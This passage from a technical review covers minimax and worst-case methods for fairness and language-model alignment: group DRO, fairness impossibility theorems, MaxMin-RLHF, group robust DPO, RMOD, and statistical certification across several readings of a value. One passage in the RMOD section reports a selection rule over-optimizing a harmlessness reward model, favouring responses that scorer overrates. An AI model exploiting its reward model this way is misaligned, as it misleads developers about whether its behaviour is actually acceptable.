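A single ball around all the data was worse for the worst group than no protection. Naming the groups accounted for most of the improvement, and the balls inside them added about five points. Those five points are less certain, because worst-group accuracy varied by four to six points between the ten runs and the new method had an extra setting to tune. As in the hospital data that Martinez and colleagues used, the groups depend partly on the outcome, so much of the gain may come from predicting high incomes more often.

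Like raw minimax, group DRO can focus on a group that no model predicts well. Konti and colleagues (2026) therefore minimize the largest group regret, using an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss. This works only if the estimate is good. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, a safety margin for sampling error lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the group appear to have far more room for improvement. In an experiment that gave each clinic different features, the new method's worst-group estimated regret was higher than that of every alternative. It did better than the alternatives in the health survey when the groups were designed to differ in lowest achievable loss.

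### When the groups are readings of the same data

None of these experiments used readings of a value, but we can infer what the overfitting result implies for them. A network that memorizes the lending data becomes the perfect classifier on those data, with gaps of 0.30 for demographic parity and zero for equal opportunity and predictive parity. Unlike the adversary in the CelebA experiment, an adversary choosing among these three readings would still raise the training objective by putting all its weight on demographic parity, because a perfect fit cannot remove a real conflict between definitions.

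The gaps under the other two readings are zero in training, however large they are for new applicants, so the adversary gives those readings no weight. The decision tree on Adult had an equal-opportunity gap of zero in training and 8.8 points on new people, so at a tolerance of 0.05 it would pass under that reading in training and fail in use. If demographic parity were not in the admissible set, all the training gaps would be zero and minimax training over readings would have no effect. The remedies should be similar to those for groups, such as regularizing the model or measuring each reading's loss on held-out data before adjusting the weights.

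A correction for sample size would also need to change. The readings all apply to the same 200 applicants, but some use fewer of them than others. Demographic parity uses all 100 members of group B, while equal opportunity uses only the 20 who are creditworthy. By the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, equal opportunity needs a margin more than twice as large.

Readings of harmlessness raise a related problem. Suppose one reading counts only physical harm and another also counts humiliation, but nobody in the training data is humiliated. If the two readings give every conversation the same label, a network can satisfy both perfectly, and no reweighting of the two will teach it how they differ. Data balancing has no direct counterpart here either, because every conversation has a label under every reading, so discarding some does not give one reading a larger share. A developer could instead collect conversations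 on which the readings disagree.

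## Training one system against several readings of a value

When readings disagree on the training data, minimax training compromises between them, but the result may not be worth having. The perfect classifier in the lending example approves the 50 creditworthy applicants in group A and the 20 in group B, and its worst gap is the 0.30 difference in approval rates. Suppose the lender retrains it to make the largest of the three gaps as small as possible while keeping the total at 70 approvals. Without a fixed total, approving almost nobody would shrink the gaps. One way is to refuse some creditworthy applicants in group A and approve the same number of uncreditworthy applicants in group B. After $k$ such swaps, for $k$ up to 15, the gap is $0.30-0.02k$ in approval rates, $0.02k$ in true positive rates and $k/(20+k)$ in precision.

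| Swaps | Approval gap | True positive gap | Precision gap | Worst gap | Readings passed at 0.10 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 | 30 |

Five swaps minimize the worst gap, because at that point the falling approval gap equals the rising precision gap. The worst gap is a third smaller than before, but ten people get the wrong decision, and the classifier now passes under only one reading, where it previously passed under two. It fails in the worst case both before and after the swaps. When no available system can pass in the worst case, the minimax solution may be a poor choice.

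A lender can reduce the largest gap further by making more mistakes. Suppose it refuses nine creditworthy applicants in group A, approves three uncreditworthy ones there, and approves six uncreditworthy ones in group B. The gaps are then 0.18, 0.18 and 0.16, with 18 wrong decisions. The three bad loans in group A bring its precision closer to group B's but do not otherwise help group B. This is levelling down again, and minimax training over readings encourages it whenever a reading measures a gap between groups.

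MinimaxFair would not find the five-swap classifier. In each round it fits a model to a weighted sum of the losses, and (ties aside) every weighted sum of these three gaps is lowest at either 0 or 15 swaps, because the precision gap rises steeply at first and then levels off. The algorithm would alternate between those two classifiers. A lottery that picks the perfect classifier (0 swaps) 59% of the time has an expected gap of about 0.18 under both demographic parity and predictive parity, which looks better than the worst gap of 0.20 at five swaps. But the bank will end up running one of the two classifiers, with a worst gap of either 0.30 or 0.43.

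### Why fairness readings conflict

The general results on such conflicts followed a public dispute, which Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness*. Journalists examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it was wrong about black defendants at twice the rate for white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair by other natural measures. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, explained why both claims could be true.

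Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Let $p$ be the share of a group with the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. Counting the group's false positives in two ways gives

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{true positive rate}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the first factor can differ. In the lending example, it is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. With a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups, the lender would wrongly approve 22.5% of the uncreditworthy applicants in group A but only 5.6% of those in group B. The false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have equal shares of creditworthy people, the classifier makes no false positives, or it never approves a creditworthy applicant.

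Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar result for risk scores. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. A group's average score must then equal $p$. Suppose also that people who repay have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and people who default have the same average score $y$. Then

$$px+(1-p)y=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

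Two groups with different values of $p$ can both satisfy this equation only if $x=1$ and $y=0$, which means perfect prediction. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) report in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* that the same work shows approximate versions of the conditions can hold at the same time only when the groups' shares are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

### Settling for approximate agreement

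Tolerating some gap between groups leaves some room to satisfy several readings at once, and Hsu and colleagues try to use it. Their method sorts an existing model's scores into bins and calculates, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. It moves people as little as possible while capping the gaps under three readings: demographic parity, equalized odds (equal true positive and false positive rates) and predictive parity. The cap on predictive parity makes the problem non-convex, so Hsu and colleagues rewrite it as an integer program, for which a solver can in principle find a provably optimal solution.

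The rewriting improved the results on COMPAS. A standard solver that looks only for a local optimum reached an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance, while the integer program reached 0.74 on the same problem. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.)

The results on new people are mixed. In one comparison, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.021 to 0.011 and the equalized odds gap from 0.033 to 0.014, while the AUC fell only from 0.832 to 0.831. But the predictive parity gap rose from 0.147 to 0.155, although the method had aimed to at least halve it. Hsu and colleagues also measure the largest gap within any one bin, which is a lenient standard because gaps can add up across bins. With ten bins, a gap of 0.02 in each can produce a difference of 0.10 between the shares of each group above the cutoff for getting a loan.

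The map of trade-offs may be the more useful product. A developer can solve the problem for many combinations of caps to see how much performance would drop if one cap were tightened. On an insurance dataset, lowering the cap for predictive parity from 0.0123 to 0.0067 reduced AUC by only 0.0012, with the other two caps unchanged.

Awasthi and colleagues model conflicts between readings as a graph instead of trying to satisfy every reading at once. Each point is a fairness criterion, and a line joins any two that cannot both hold. Fixing one criterion costs money and violates those joined to it, and users then complain about the violated criteria. The developer tries to minimize the total cost of repairs and complaints over time. In the lending example, any two of the three readings can hold exactly, but all three cannot. The model represents this by adding points for pairs of criteria.

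When complaints follow a stable pattern, the best long-run policy is to find the compatible set of criteria that leads to the smallest loss from complaints and keep using it. This is a sensible way to run a service, but it violates some reading indefinitely, so the system cannot pass a worst-case test. It also favours readings whose supporters complain loudly. Awasthi and colleagues tested their algorithms only on artificial data.

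### Putting rewards on a common scale

The three gaps in the lending example at least share a unit. Work on language models usually scores responses with rewards, where higher is better, so the minimax problem becomes a maximin one: maximize the smallest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty, with strength $\beta$, discourages it from moving far from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The standard assumption is that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

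$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

This formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every harmlessness reward would therefore fit people's choices just as well, but it could stop harmlessness from ever being the smallest reward. So the smallest of several rewards is meaningful only after someone fixes their zero points. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward is lower than all the others for every response, it largely determines the maximin solution.

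Suppose the reference model's helpfulness rewards have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while its harmlessness rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model X scores 4 for helpfulness and 1.5 for harmlessness, and model Y scores 7 and 1. X has the higher minimum raw reward, 1.5 against 1. If we subtract the means and divide by the standard deviations, X scores 0 and 1.5 and Y scores 1.5 and 1, so Y now has the higher minimum, 1 against 0. But standardizing, like rescaling by the observed range, hides how serious a difference is.

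Wang and colleagues use a different correction:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. Adding a constant to the reward no longer changes anything, since the constant cancels. A short calculation shows that the subtracted term is the highest reward, net of the penalty, that any model could achieve on that prompt. Maximizing the smallest corrected reward is therefore the same as minimizing the largest regret.

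Regret can be used to choose the system whose largest shortfall from the best available system, under any one reading, is smallest, but that system may still not comply. If no available system does well under some reading, a model can have zero regret there and still miss the tolerance.

### Objectives, people and readings

Language-model researchers use the maximin rule for several purposes. One is to balance competing objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These are different values, and a developer can accept a little less of one for more of the other without misunderstanding either. Another is to serve people with different preferences. Some users want short answers and others want long ones, and a system that knows who is asking can sometimes satisfy both.

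Two readings of harmlessness are competing interpretations of the same requirement. A reply that humiliates a user is harmless if only physical harm counts and harmful if emotional harm counts too, whoever is asking. A higher score under the narrow reading does not make the reply acceptable to someone who holds the broad one. MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization train for groups of people, and Robust Multi-Objective Decoding handles competing objectives. Their experiments did not test readings of a single value, so applying these methods to readings is an extrapolation.

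### MaxMin-RLHF: a reward model for each group

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, which amounts to averaging their preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the resulting reward differs more from a group's own reward as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They call the consequence for the trained model an impossibility result. That term slightly overstates the finding, since no single model can be optimal for two groups that want different things. MaxMin-RLHF also returns a single model, so it changes who bears the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

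Training has two stages. The developer first sorts users into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. Refit each reward model on the users assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

The language model $\pi$ then trains on

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

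where $r_u$ is the reward of cluster $u$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. At each step, the algorithm finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise that reward. It gives all the weight to one cluster at a time, where MinimaxFair shifts weight gradually.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the test shows that the method can satisfy a preference that would otherwise be neglected, but not how it handles preferences that conflict.

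The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. The table gives the win rate against the original model for the group in each pair that did worse.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
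| P2 | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The advantage over training on the lopsided data is large, at 8.5 to 12.4 points. But training one ordinary reward model on equal numbers of users from each group closes more than half of that gap in every case. The rest is hard to distinguish from chance, because the test used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points. GPT-4 also both played the users and scored the answers.

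Wang and colleagues ran a harder comparison with Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), starts with a separate model $\pi_k$ for each objective and combines them as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

A search for the worst case sets the weights $\lambda_k$ and needs no further reinforcement learning. The methods compared with this one are MaxMin-RLHF, using standardized rewards, and "reward soups", which average the separate models with equal weights. Each figure is a method's win rate against the reference model on that method's worst objective.

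| Penalty $\beta$ | Equal-weight soup | MaxMin-RLHF | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.8% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF had a poorer worst-case result than a method that does not optimize for the worst case. With the weaker penalty, all three methods did worse than the untrained reference model on helpfulness. MPO's lead is consistent with the case for minimizing regret, but MPO also trains in a completely different way, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If a developer already had one model for each reading of a value, MPO could in principle combine them with little computation, although running the combination requires keeping every model in memory.

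### Group robust preference optimization

A developer can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Its loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model did. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the minimax rule to this loss:

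$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha}\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g).$$

Here $D_g$ holds the pairs from group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. (The paper shortens the method's name to GRPO, which usually means group *relative policy* optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

Training closely resembles the group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues, with pairs of responses as the examples. The main difference is that it draws groups in proportion to their size, then corrects for size when it updates the group weights and the model. The convergence guarantee is similar and also requires convex losses, a condition met when the developer trains only the model's last layer.

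The main experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions for each country. Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, learned to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss had a lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than its non-robust counterpart. The robust version put extra weight on groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so balancing the groups by size would not have helped them.

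Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers little benefit when groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that the worst-case objective may be too conservative. They suggest mixing it with the average loss, but leave open how to weight the two.

A developer could collect pairs of responses for each reading, labelled by which response complies better, and train on them with DPO. The losses for all readings would share a formula and a starting value, since the model equals the reference when training starts, so $h=0$ and every loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This helps when comparing readings, but their noise levels would still differ, and equal losses need not mean equally serious violations.

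Applying Ramesh and colleagues' method to readings of a value raises two problems. They put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give Nigerian answers to Nigerian questions and Japanese answers to Japanese ones. Naming the reading in the prompt would teach a chatbot to avoid humiliating people only when the prompt asked for the broad reading of harmlessness. If the prompt doesn't name the reading and two readings prefer opposite responses in the same pair, their losses are $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. The larger of these is smallest at $h=0$, so minimax training on that pair alone would leave the model unchanged.

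### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

The worst case can also guide a model while it writes, without any retraining of the model itself. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) present such a method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. It needs a value function $V_g$ for each objective $g$, a small model that predicts the final reward from a partly written response. At each step, with $y^t$ written so far, RMOD tries to solve

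$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\ \lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(x,y^t;\pi)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the weights $w_g$ sum to one and a larger $\lambda$ makes the predicted rewards count for more against the penalty.

In practice, the reference model proposes $K$ possible continuations $z_1,\dots,z_K$, typically 16 blocks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The weights start equal, and RMOD updates them several times by

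$$w_g\leftarrow w_g\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_k)\,e^{\lambda\sum_j w_jV_j(z_k)}\,\lambda w_gV_g(z_k)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Objectives with high predicted rewards lose weight relative to those with low ones. RMOD then keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value and moves on to the next block.

Suppose two continuations are equally likely. The first has predicted rewards of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second has 0.8 and 1.0. Equal weights favour the first, by 1.1 to 0.9. With $\lambda=1$, the worst-case weights put everything on harmlessness, so RMOD picks the second. In the exact solution, objectives that keep some weight have equal expected rewards, and any objective with no weight has a higher one. This resembles the ties between worst-off groups in minimax training.

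RMOD uses the worst case within each response, which is stricter than MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose a model's rewards under two objectives are 1 and 0 on one prompt and 0 and 1 on another. Each objective averages 0.5, so the minimum under MaxMin-RLHF is 0.5, but the average of the per-prompt minimums, as in RMOD, is 0. When the objectives are readings of a value, the stricter version rules out a chatbot that violates a different reading in every conversation while keeping the average for each reading acceptable.

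Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2b-it, another model with about 2 billion parameters, using 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A response wins if its lower score of the two beats the lower score of the reference model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rates were:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% |
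| Decoding with equal weights | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

The lead over equal weights is 1.5 points, about the standard error of each figure. The lead looks clearer on the reward models that guided the decoding, where the average worst-case reward is 1.27 against 1.12 for equal weights, but we would expect a method to do well on the scores it optimizes. A win also does not show that a response is within a tolerance, since it can beat the reference model's response and still be unacceptable on both criteria.

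In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Son and colleagues had the model write 16 complete responses and kept the one with the highest worst-case reward. These responses won 52.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those chosen by average reward. They attribute the drop to over-optimization of the harmlessness reward model, meaning that the selection favored responses this model overrated. A maximin rule depends heavily on whichever scorer gives the lowest marks, so a wrongly specified reading of a value could cause a similar drop.

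Son and colleagues tested RMOD with increasing numbers of objectives by asking for one-sentence comments on everyday situations and scoring them for up to ten values, rights and duties, such as autonomy, compassion and respect. RMOD beat equal weights throughout, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number of objectives rose to ten. Some decline is unavoidable, because adding an objective can never raise the best achievable minimum. Adding the objectives in reverse order lowered the worst-case reward when there were only two objectives, which suggests that a few difficult ones cause much of the drop. Likewise, the hardest reading in an admissible set should matter more than the number of readings.

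RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, only slightly more than the 3.14 seconds for other decoding methods of the same kind. The model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses took 0.32 seconds and kept most of the benefit.

### Alternatives from 2026

Two methods from 2026 work on the direction of each training step instead of searching for worst-case weights alone. The gradient of a loss shows how to change the model's parameters to lower that loss fastest, and conflicting objectives have gradients that point in conflicting directions. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, look for a step that improves every objective at once. They divide each gradient by its loss $L_i$ and choose non-negative weights $c_i$ that sum to one and minimize

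$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i}\Big\rVert.$$

They then use these weights to combine the original gradients. Dividing by the loss gives more weight to objectives that still seem far from their optimum. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that this works because every objective uses the same DPO formula, so the losses are comparable.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared this method with equal weights and with group DRO, treating helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness as the groups. On Gemma-2-2b-it, the lowest net win rate across the four objectives (wins minus losses against the best response in the dataset) was 5.6 points for the new method, 5.3 for group DRO, 5.2 for equal weights and 4.7 for the model before training. On a smaller Qwen model, group DRO did slightly worse than equal weights on its worst objective. Upweighting the worst objective made almost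 no difference in either case. The objectives may not conflict enough for it to matter. Honesty and truthfulness are close to being two readings of one value, and the researchers observe that they often agree.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that lets the user set the weight of each objective. At each step, RACO averages the objectives' gradients using those weights, then adds a correction that favours whichever objectives would otherwise improve least. To stop the correction from overriding the user's priorities, RACO caps each objective's coefficient in it at the user's weight for that objective, then rescales the result. In tests on summarization and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, RACO gave better trade-offs than the existing methods it was compared with.

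Under RACO's convergence theorem, training settles only at points where no small change to the parameters would improve the user's weighted loss to first order. That is a reasonable goal for objectives such as brevity and accuracy, since users can say how much they care about each. But when the objectives are readings of harmlessness, it is again unclear what a weight of 0.4 on one reading would mean, and a model could settle at such a point while still failing under one of the readings.

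## Certifying that every reading is satisfied

A developer who has trained a system for the worst case still has to show that it passes when tested on new data. Training losses are a poor guide, as the decision tree on the Adult data showed. A fresh test set is more reliable. It can be fairly small because it is used to evaluate only one finished system, whereas a bound based on training losses has to hold for every model that training might have produced.

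Let $p_r$ be the system's failure rate under reading $r$, meaning the share of new cases in which it violates the value as $r$ defines it. The claim to certify is

$$p_r \le \tau \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

Like the worst-case verdict, this claim carries over to every weighted average of the readings, provided the weights are the same for every case. A critic who can pick, for each conversation, whichever reading the reply violates will find more failures. Let $q$ be the share of cases that fail under at least one reading. If each of ten readings has a 1% failure rate and no case fails under more than one, $q$ is 10%.

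### Testing each reading separately

Factories faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each standard at significance level $\alpha$, so a fabric that misses a standard has at most probability $\alpha$ of passing that test. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger published it in a journal in 1982.

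With readings in place of standards, suppose the system's failure rate under some reading $j$ is above $\tau$. It can get a certificate only by passing every test, including the one for $j$, so

$$P(\text{pass every test}) \;\le\; P(\text{pass the test for } j) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most $\alpha$, however many readings there are and however their results are related. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the same proof for trials that compare two versions of a drug. The tests can also differ in kind, which suits readings that measure different things. For example, some of Berger's nine standards concern averages and others concern the proportion of samples that pass.

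Researchers who run many tests have to make each one stricter when any single success would count. If a system narrowly failed under ten readings and the developer could advertise whichever ones it passed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false pass about 40% of the time. When every test has to succeed, the tests don't need to be stricter, because the developer has only one opportunity to reach a false conclusion, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains.

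The joint test is often stricter than its stated level. If a system just fails under two readings and the tests are independent, it passes both with probability $\alpha^2$, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out. At the 5% level, that is 0.25%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions the option of relaxing the tests to compensate. In this example, testing each reading at 22.4% would raise the joint error to 5%.

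But Berger shows that the hardest case is a product that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. A system like that would pass the relaxed tests 22.4% of the time. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rejects relaxing the tests for similar reasons. Some drugs must work on two outcomes to count as effective. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The guidance says that relaxing the significance level could undermine the conclusion about each outcome. The same objection applies to readings, since a worst-case certificate is supposed to protect the people who hold the least favourable one.

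### How many cases a joint pass needs

Certifying every reading does reduce power, the probability that a system that complies gets its certificate. The simplest test of one reading runs the system on $n$ fresh cases, drawn independently from the kind of use the certificate is meant to cover, and passes it only if it fails none of them. With $\tau = 5\%$, a system that fails 5% of the time or more passes with probability at most $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$.

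A system with a true failure rate of 1% is well within the tolerance, but it has only a $0.99^{59} \approx 55\%$ chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. If there are ten readings and their failures are independent, its chance of passing all ten tests is $0.99^{590}$, or about 0.3%.

Assuming that failures are independent across readings gives the developer close to the lowest chance of passing every reading. When the same 59 cases are used for every reading, that chance is $(1-q)^{59}$, where $q$ is the probability that a case fails at least one reading. If each reading's failure rate is fixed, $q$ falls as the failures overlap more, so the chance of passing rises.

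| Ten readings, each with a 1% failure rate | Cases failing under at least one reading ($q$) | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The same cases fail under every reading | 1% | 55% |
| Heavy overlap | 2% | 30% |
| Moderate overlap | 5% | 5% |
| Independent failures | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| No case fails under two readings | 10% | 0.2% |

Readings of one value often overlap. For example, anything harmful under a reading that counts only physical harm is also harmful under one that counts emotional harm too. If all ten readings are nested like this, anything that satisfies the broadest one also satisfies the other nine.

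If no shared case fails under any reading, the test supports the claim that $q$ itself is at most 5%. This is stronger than the claim the developer set out to prove, because it covers even a critic who picks a reading for each conversation. A system with $q$ near 10% does not meet this stricter standard, so it rarely passes.

A developer who needs only the original claim can run more cases and allow a few failures. With 208 cases and up to five failures under each reading, a system that fails 5% of the time still passes a given test less than 5% of the time. A system that fails 1% of the time passes a given test 98% of the time and all ten independent tests 83% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the general rule of keeping the significance level fixed and adjusting the power. If the developer accepts a probability $\beta$ of missing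 a good system, each of the $M$ tests should miss it with probability at most $\beta/M$. For ten readings and $\beta = 20\%$, each test needs 98% power.

The FDA's guidance gives an example of the same loss, in which two independent outcomes are each tested with 80% power and the joint power is 64%. The FDA advises thinking carefully before requiring more than two outcomes. Automated tests of a chatbot cost much less than recruiting patients, so a developer can often afford to test ten readings, but the cost rises quickly if people have to judge each reply.

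Readings that compare groups need even more data. In the lending example there are 100 applicants in each group, and the overall approval rate is 35%. If both groups had that rate, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of about 0.067. Certifying at the 5% level that the true gap is under 0.10 requires an observed gap at least 1.645 standard errors, or 0.11, below that tolerance. Even an observed gap of zero would not be enough, because it is only 0.10 below. The lender would need about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of certifying a classifier with no true gap.

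### Why the largest observed error is too large

An auditor might skip the tests and simply report the highest error rate found in any group. On average, this overstates the highest true rate. Suppose ten groups of 100 people each have a true error rate of 10%. Each observed rate has a standard error of three percentage points, and some groups will be unlucky. The largest of the ten observed rates is about 14.6% on average, using a normal approximation. In general,

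$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_g \hat p_g\big] \;\ge\; \max_g p_g,$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the observed error rate of group $g$ and $p_g$ is its true rate. At a tolerance of 12%, this system complies for every group, but at least one group's observed rate would exceed the tolerance about nine times in ten.

The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as each group gets larger. When readings are scored on the same cases, the bias also shrinks as their failures overlap more, and it disappears if the same cases fail under every reading.

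Choosing between systems creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 100 cases each, all with a true error rate of 10%, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. On average, that model's observed error rate will be just under 5%. A developer who has used a test set to choose a system therefore needs a new test set to certify that system.

### The four-fifths rule

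US employment regulators have long used a worst-group test that compares observed rates directly. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects applicants from one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. With $s_g$ as the selection rate of group $g$, an employer stays clear of the rule when

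$$\frac{\min_g s_g}{\max_g s_g} \ge 0.8.$$

This is the worst case over groups under a single reading, demographic parity, scored as a ratio. The perfect lending classifier would have a ratio of $0.20/0.50 = 0.40$, so it would fail badly if the rule applied to loans.

Small samples can also make a fair employer fail the test. If the true selection rate is 20% in two groups of 100 applicants, the observed ratio falls below 0.8 about 43% of the time. Adding groups makes failure more likely, because chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The Guidelines partly allow for this, since a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. An observed ratio above 0.8 also doesn't show that the true ratio is above 0.8.

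The rule's future is in doubt. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the Guidelines' treatment of disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Disparate impact is discrimination through a practice's effects, whatever the employer intended. The federal personnel office removed its references to the Guidelines, effective July 31, with limited effect on private employers.

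The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to go further. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says its rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines, so different agencies could apply different versions of the test to the same employer.

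### Bounds that hold for every group at once

The intersection-union test gives one answer for the whole list. A court or a hospital may also want to know which groups a system serves acceptably, and each of those claims is another chance to be wrong. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides bounds on each group's disparity that all hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The disparity $\epsilon(G)$ of a group $G$ is its average score minus a target, such as the average for everyone. The auditor needs only the system's predictions on held-out data.

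The method uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result could vary by chance by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the held-out data, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity in the new sample is from the original one, scaled so that small groups do not swamp the rest.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all the groups.
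4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value $t^*$ that 95% of the recorded differences do not exceed.

The lower bound for each group is then

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{lb}}(G) = \hat\epsilon(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat P(G)^2},$$

where $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the observed disparity, $\hat P(G)$ is the group's share of the data and $\hat s(G)$ is the scaling factor. With a suitable factor, the margin for all but very small groups is proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Upper bounds work in the same way, and they are what an auditor needs when a high score is bad.

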